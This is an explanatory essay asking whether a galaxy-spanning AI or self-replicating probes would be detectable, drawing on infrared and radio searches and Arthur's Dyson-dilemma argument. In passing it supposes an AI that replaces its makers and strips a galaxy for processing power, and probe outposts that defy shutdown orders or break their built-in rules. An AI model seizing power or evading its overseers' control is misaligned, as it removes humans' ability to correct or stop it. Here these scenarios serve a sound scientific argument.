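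A deliberate police force might do better. In his episode on the zoo hypothesis, Arthur considers advanced civilizations that enforce a galactic quarantine. But to catch every exception early, the enforcers would have to be present almost everywhere and agree on the policy for billions of years. They would then have filled the galaxy themselves, and any of their outposts could become the next exception.

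### Could one mind span the galaxy?

The enforcers would agree easily if they were all parts of a single mind. Arthur (2025), in *The Fermi Paradox & The Hivemind Dilemma*, asks whether hive minds and distributed consciousness might answer the paradox. He spends about five minutes on "Cognitive Horizon Limits". Under a later heading that includes "the Fallacy of Galactic Planning", he discusses Isaac Asimov's Gaia, a planet with a shared mind, and Galaxia, the proposal to extend that mind to the whole galaxy. A chapter after that covers "Galactic Civilizations & Fragmented Minds".

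The difficulty is the speed of light, because a question sent from one edge of the galaxy takes 100,000 years to reach the other, and the answer takes just as long to return. Ten billion years, roughly the age of the galaxy, is enough time for 50,000 such exchanges. A computer the size of Earth could send as many signals across its diameter and back in about 70 minutes.

Faster thinking makes this problem worse. If each part of the mind thinks a million times faster than a human, it does the equivalent of 200 billion years of human thinking while it waits for a reply from the far side of the galaxy. Even between the Sun and the nearest star, a reply takes more than eight years, or more than eight million years of thinking at that speed. Each part would have to make nearly all its decisions alone, and it is hard to see how the parts would still be one mind.

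Central control has the same problem. Ivliev wants the launching civilization to keep the authority to shut down any outpost. If an outpost 10,000 light-years away started building probes against orders, the news would take 10,000 years to reach home, and the order to stop would take another 10,000 to return. By then, rogue probes travelling at Ivliev's figure of 1 percent of the speed of light could have spread up to 200 light-years, a region that contains about 80,000 star systems at the density Ivliev assumes. The order would arrive far too late, so the scheme would have to depend mostly on its other safeguard, local audits.

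The machines might not need to communicate if every copy carried the same unchangeable rule. Digital copying can be extremely accurate, and *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* rejects the idea that copying errors must build up over the generations. But a probe that has to mine an unfamiliar asteroid and repair itself without help must be able to learn without weakening the rule. With a billion outposts, the top of Ivliev's range, the chance that any given one ever breaks the rule would have to be well below one in a billion.

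## Would a galaxy-spanning AI be visible?

Machines that spread between the stars would need energy and raw material wherever they went, whether they formed one mind or a billion independent copies. Starlight is the largest steady supply of energy we know of. Collecting much of it would dim the star in visible light, and the machines would have to release the same energy as heat. If they did this around most stars, the whole galaxy would look odd through a telescope, even if they never sent a message.

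In 1960, the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed looking for this heat. He first wrote of a "spherical shell" around a star, but a solid shell would be unstable. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), he soon explained that he meant a swarm of separate collectors in orbit. A Dyson swarm can also grow gradually, since the first few hundred collectors are useful on their own.

### The Dyson dilemma

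In the description of *Fermi Paradox: The Dyson Dilemma v2.0* (2016), Arthur presents the dilemma as a contradiction between the lack of Dyson spheres and "their seeming inevitable construction by growth-oriented technological civilizations". *Fermi Paradox, Dyson Sphere, Kardashev Scale and Futuristic Space Science (Part 1)* (2017) gives a fuller version. It is an unsigned blog post that appears to reproduce the script of his original video, and although it doesn't name Arthur, the term and the argument match his. In this version, a growing civilization slowly encloses its own star and uses the power to launch colony ships, and the colonies then do the same. Even very slow growth would fill the galaxy in a million years or so, which raises the question of why we can see any stars at all.

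The argument has five assumptions:

- Cultures tend to grow when they have the resources to do so comfortably.
- No power source is vastly better than a star.
- Travel faster than light, or to parallel worlds, is impossible or at least very hard.
- Dyson swarms are practical to build.
- Intelligent species don't always kill themselves off without another intelligence replacing them.

AI falls under the last of these. According to the script, an AI that replaces its makers is a smarter technological civilization, more capable of building swarms and probably more aggressive. Even a single mind that wanted no rivals or offspring would probably want more processing power. It could build a computer powered by an entire star, known as a Matrioshka brain, and then send out simpler ships to bring back other stars. The script imagines it emptying a galaxy without colonizing it, by packing the galaxy's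 hydrogen into a cluster of red dwarfs a hundred light-years across.

The argument also assumes that an AI would want more processing power, but one with a finite task might finish it and stop. Still, this part of the argument applies to peaceful successors as well as murderous ones, because it doesn't depend on how the AI came to power.

Probes would have had plenty of time to cross the galaxy, even if they stopped along the way. At a tenth of the speed of light, they would need a million years to travel 100,000 light-years. If they stopped every 10 light-years and spent 500 years at each stop building their successors, the 10,000 stops would add 5 million years. With stops of 10,000 years each, the whole crossing would take 101 million years, about one percent of the galaxy's age.

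Michael Hart's 1975 argument started from the observation that no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now, which he called Fact A. According to Centauri Dreams, the astronomer Jason Wright considers Hart's argument the most influential formulation of the paradox. Fact A is evidence against even small machines if they would come here and not hide, whereas the Dyson dilemma concerns machines anywhere that use a lot of energy.

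### The heat of a swarm

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. A swarm that absorbed all of it would warm up until it radiated just as much, so the system's total light would stay the same and only its wavelength would change. For a swarm at temperature T, in kelvin, the radiating area A and the wavelength λ at which the heat peaks are

A = L / (σT⁴)

λ ≈ 2,900 / T micrometres

where L is the star's power and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^-8. At 300 K, about room temperature, the heat peaks near 10 micrometres, in the infrared. The area is 8.3 × 10^23 square metres, which is a sphere 1.7 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. At one kilogram per square metre, the swarm would weigh about 30 percent more than Mars, so a solar system has enough material for one.

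A better power source wouldn't hide the machines. *Fermi Paradox, Simulation Hypothesis and Transhumanism (Part 2)* (2017), apparently the second half of the same script, points out that controlled fusion and the direct conversion of matter to energy also produce waste heat. A civilization that kept growing on either would eventually outshine the stars in infrared. Only a power source that broke the laws of thermodynamics would avoid this.

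In a 2023 episode on searching for Dyson spheres, Arthur also asks whether dark matter or the great voids between galaxies could be swarms. The same difficulty applies, because swarms emit infrared light.

### What the searches have found

The G-HAT survey (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies) used data from WISE, a NASA satellite that mapped the sky at four infrared wavelengths from 3.4 to 22 micrometres. Its framework paper, *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014), starts from the principle that a civilization must dispose of as much energy as it collects or generates. The team modelled each galaxy as ordinary starlight plus waste heat equal to some fraction of that starlight. Among about 100,000 galaxies, *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015) found none with waste heat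 above 85 percent of the starlight.

The limit is loose because warm dust also turns starlight into infrared. If further observations confirm that the infrared in all these galaxies is mostly natural, the limit will fall to 50 percent, but a galaxy in which machines had enclosed a third of the stars could still fall below it.

But a galaxy wouldn't stay partly enclosed for long if the machines kept going. In the example with 500-year stops, the crossing takes 6 million years, less than a thousandth of the galaxy's age. The survey is therefore good evidence against machines that enclose nearly every star they reach. If the galaxies average 100 billion stars, it covered ten quadrillion stars. The script suggests that fewer than one star in a quadrillion produces a civilization able to build swarms. The survey supports a figure about that low, though only for civilizations that fill their galaxies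 and radiate at the wavelengths WISE could see.

Within the Milky Way, astronomers can look for a partial swarm around a single star. In 2024, Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden, searched about 5 million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years and picked out seven with unexplained infrared light. All seven are M dwarfs (small, cool, red stars). *Project Hephaistos – III* (Korn, Suazo and colleagues, 2026) lists the swarms that would fit the infrared light. They would have temperatures from 100 to 275 K and intercept 7 to 17 percent of the star's light. The paper also added three similar stars and found that all ten had the properties of ordinary mature M dwarfs. Those with spectra showed no sign of youth, which counted against dusty disks around young stars as the source of the infrared light.

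At least some of the extra light comes from galaxies far behind the stars. The James Webb Space Telescope observed two of the seven candidates, D and E, in July and September 2025. *Project Hephaistos – IV* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reports a distant galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. WISE's images are too blurry to separate the two, so its measurements combined the galaxy's heat with the star's. A real swarm at these temperatures would lie within about one Earth–Sun distance of its star, so the two would appear as a single point even in Webb's images.

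Radio observations had already traced the infrared from candidate G to a background galaxy. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked the other nine by comparing each star's position with the centre of its infrared light and looking for faint neighbours in older images. They found significant contamination for B and C, suggestive evidence for A and marginal evidence for E, F, H and J. Candidates D and I showed no obvious sign of it. But Webb has since found a galaxy behind D, so the lack of evidence against I doesn't mean much. (The Garrett on this paper, and on the Webb one, is the same astronomer who proposed AI as the Great Filter.)

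The original search underestimated how often such coincidences would happen. It put the chance of a suitable galaxy lying within 3.25 arcseconds of a given star at 1.2 in 100,000, and applied this to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at both of its longest wavelengths, which gives two or three cases. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some of those stars may have been bright enough to detect only because a galaxy lay behind them. The same chance applied to all 5 million stars gives about 60 cases. They consider that figure unrealistically high, since other checks would have removed many of those galaxies, but it is high enough to make seven false alarms plausible.

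If background galaxies explain the remaining candidates, the search has found no large, warm swarms. The result is weaker evidence against cold swarms, swarms that intercept only a few percent of their star's light, or swarms around stars that the team rejected because they looked young. *A Less Terrifying Universe* (2025) describes another 2024 search, which reported 54 candidates from the infrared light of main-sequence stars. Background galaxies could also account for some of those.

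Radio searches test whether anyone is transmitting. Breakthrough Listen, the largest current programme, points a telescope at a target, then away from it, and keeps only signals that disappear when the telescope points away. *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Intelligent Life* (2019) covered 1,327 nearby stars and found no candidates, which excluded transmitters above 2.1 × 10^12 watts for the stars observed from Green Bank and 9.1 × 10^12 watts for those observed from Parkes. These limits apply only to the frequencies and times observed. Choza, Bautista and colleagues (2023) extended the search to 97 nearby galaxies. Observing a galaxy takes in a huge number of stars at once, but a transmitter 10,000 times as far away must be 100 million times as powerful to look equally bright. Nobody has confirmed an artificial signal from any of these targets. This is weak evidence against a galaxy-spanning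 AI, because such an AI might have no reason to broadcast and could communicate with its outposts in narrow beams that miss us.

### Thrifty, cold and patient machines

An AI could span the galaxy without enclosing any stars. Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. If machines used that much at each of 100 billion stars, they would use 1.7 × 10^28 watts in total. Centauri Dreams gives the power of a whole galaxy as 4 × 10^37 watts, so the machines would use about one part in two billion of it, far too little for G-HAT to detect.

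A comfortable life doesn't seem to require a swarm either. Centauri Dreams describes a paper by Ravi Kopparapu of NASA in which 30 billion people have a high standard of living and still use much less energy than their planet receives from sunlight.

But thrift would hide a civilization only for as long as it lasted. A civilization that used all the sunlight falling on an Earth-like planet, and then increased its energy use by 1 percent a year, would need the whole output of its star after about 2,150 years. At 0.01 percent a year, it would take 215,000 years. Only a civilization that almost stopped growing could stay inconspicuous for a billion years, and as with quiet machines, a single exception would be enough to defeat the explanation. A thrifty AI with an outpost at every star would also have one here, so to go unnoticed it would have to hide from us or deliberately skip the Sun.

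*The Dark Planet Why the Fermi Paradox Survives Critique*, a LessWrong post, defends AI as the Great Filter on the grounds that an advanced AI civilization either makes itself undetectable or collapses. The post suggests that such a civilization would have no reason to cross the universe if it could create virtual ones more efficiently at home. But however efficient it is, a machine that wants to run as many virtual worlds as possible can run twice as many with twice the power, so efficiency alone gives it no reason to stop at one planet.

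Lowering the temperature is a more promising way to hide. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to temperature, so a computer at 50 K can in principle do six times as much computation per joule as one at 300 K. Its heat would peak near 58 micrometres, well beyond the longest wavelength WISE observed. It would need 1,296 times as much radiating area to shed the same heat, because the area required goes up as 1/T⁴. An AI that cared mainly about computation might find this worthwhile and could then escape the WISE searches without trying to.

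Hiding from every kind of infrared telescope is much harder. If the radiators around one Sun-like star ran at 10 K and had a mass of one kilogram per square metre, they would weigh about a third as much as the Sun and form a sphere about 1,500 times as wide as Earth's orbit. According to the script, a swarm large enough to be that cold would block the light of other stars and exert gravity on its neighbours.

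The machines might also be waiting. The universe is cooling as it expands, so an AI could store its energy and do most of its thinking later, when each joule allows more computation. The gain could be very large if the AI can wait long enough. This is known as aestivation, after the summer dormancy of some animals, and Arthur gives it a chapter in *5 Fermi Paradox Explanations I Love, 7 That Fall Flat*.

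However, a sleeping AI that left every star burning would waste most of the energy it was saving for later. In a billion years the Sun radiates away energy equivalent to the mass of about 22 Earths, and the galaxy's other stars are losing energy too. The second half of the script compares such a civilization to someone in a bunker whose canned food will go bad. To save the fuel, the civilization would have to expand as fast as possible and pull matter off the stars, which would be about as visible as a Dyson swarm.

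Swarms built by machines that later failed could be missing too. According to Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025), the astronomer Brian Lacki argues that the collectors in a swarm need orbits at many different angles to catch light in all directions. Many of those orbits cross or pass close together, so collisions might destroy a swarm that no one steers. The searches are therefore better evidence about machines that keep working than about machines that failed.

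### Fast expanders and what we would see

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, by Hanson, Martin and colleagues, develops the idea of very fast expansion into the "grabby aliens" model. Moore (2022), who reviewed the paper for Centauri Dreams, considers it a significant advance on the Fermi paradox.

The model begins with a puzzle about when advanced life appears. If a planet has to get through n very unlikely steps before it produces a species like ours, the chance of finishing them all within a time t increases as t^n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Some stars will shine for far longer than the Sun, so most advanced life should appear in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 percent of it should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three steps and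 no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" offers an explanation for why humanity appeared so early in the universe's history. In its model, "loud" civilizations expand, change how their regions of space look and prevent species like ours from arising there. Any species that evolves independently must therefore do so before loud civilizations have filled all of space. The model applies whether the loud civilizations are biological or machine.

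How much we should expect to see depends on their speed. If a civilization starts d light-years away and expands at a fraction v of the speed of light, we can see it for this many years before it arrives:

d × (1/v − 1)

If a civilization a billion light-years away expanded toward us at a tenth of the speed of light, light from the start of its expansion would reach us 9 billion years before the civilization did. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, the gap would be only about 110 million years.

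The same comparison applies to all potential observers. After t years, light from a civilization expanding at a fraction v of the speed of light fills a sphere of radius t light-years, and the civilization fills one of radius vt. The share of the lit volume it hasn't yet reached is 1 − v³. At a tenth of the speed of light, this is 99.9 percent, so nearly everyone its light has reached could see it before it arrived. At nine-tenths it is 27 percent, and at 99 percent of the speed of light it is 3 percent.

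Probes at a tenth of the speed of light, like Hart's, are therefore too slow for fast expansion to explain why we see nothing. The explanation works if an AI can launch probes at nearly the speed of light and stop them at their destination, and if loud civilizations are rare. The several thousand empires Arthur mentions would be rare, since the universe contains many billions of galaxies. He suggests that humanity may soon become another such empire.

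We could only have evolved where loud machines hadn't arrived, so the emptiness of the Milky Way is weak evidence of how common they are elsewhere. This selection effect matters less for the G-HAT galaxies. Machines expanding at a tenth of the speed of light from a galaxy 100 million light-years away would take a billion years to reach us, and we could see what they had done to their own galaxy for 900 million of those years.

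### Arthur's case for rare builders

Arthur concludes from the missing swarms that technological civilizations almost never occur. Life, complex animals and even intelligent species like dolphins and elephants could still be common. Species that build advanced technology would be rare, because evolution doesn't necessarily favour intelligence and intelligence doesn't necessarily lead to technology.

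The description of Arthur's *Human Uniqueness and Oddity* (April 2026) says "Maybe aliens aren't rare—maybe humans are" and raises the possibility that human oddities are the real Great Filter. Arthur spends more than 15 minutes cataloguing these oddities, from cognitive and emotional traits to life history, culture and tool use. He then asks which would make the best filters and sorts them into three "gates": energy and manipulation, information, and scalability and motivation. For example, a dolphin might be very clever but would have trouble lighting a fire.

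An earlier chapter covers "Compounding Probability", the idea that a combination of traits can be extremely rare even if no single trait is. If fifteen independent traits each occurred in one species in ten, only one species in a quadrillion would have all fifteen.

The traits are unlikely to be independent, though. Hands, tools and large brains probably encouraged one another, and a species with several of them may be much more likely to acquire the rest. Any technological species could also list its own peculiarities, including many that technology doesn't require. Arthur allows for other routes to technology in a final chapter, "Alien Alternatives", and the more routes there are, the less our own peculiarities can explain the Fermi paradox.

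The idea that builders are rare passes Arthur's test for a solution because it explains the absence of machines as well as aliens. It also doesn't require every civilization to make the same choice. The script adds that the conclusion is testable, because finding a Dyson sphere would prove it wrong.
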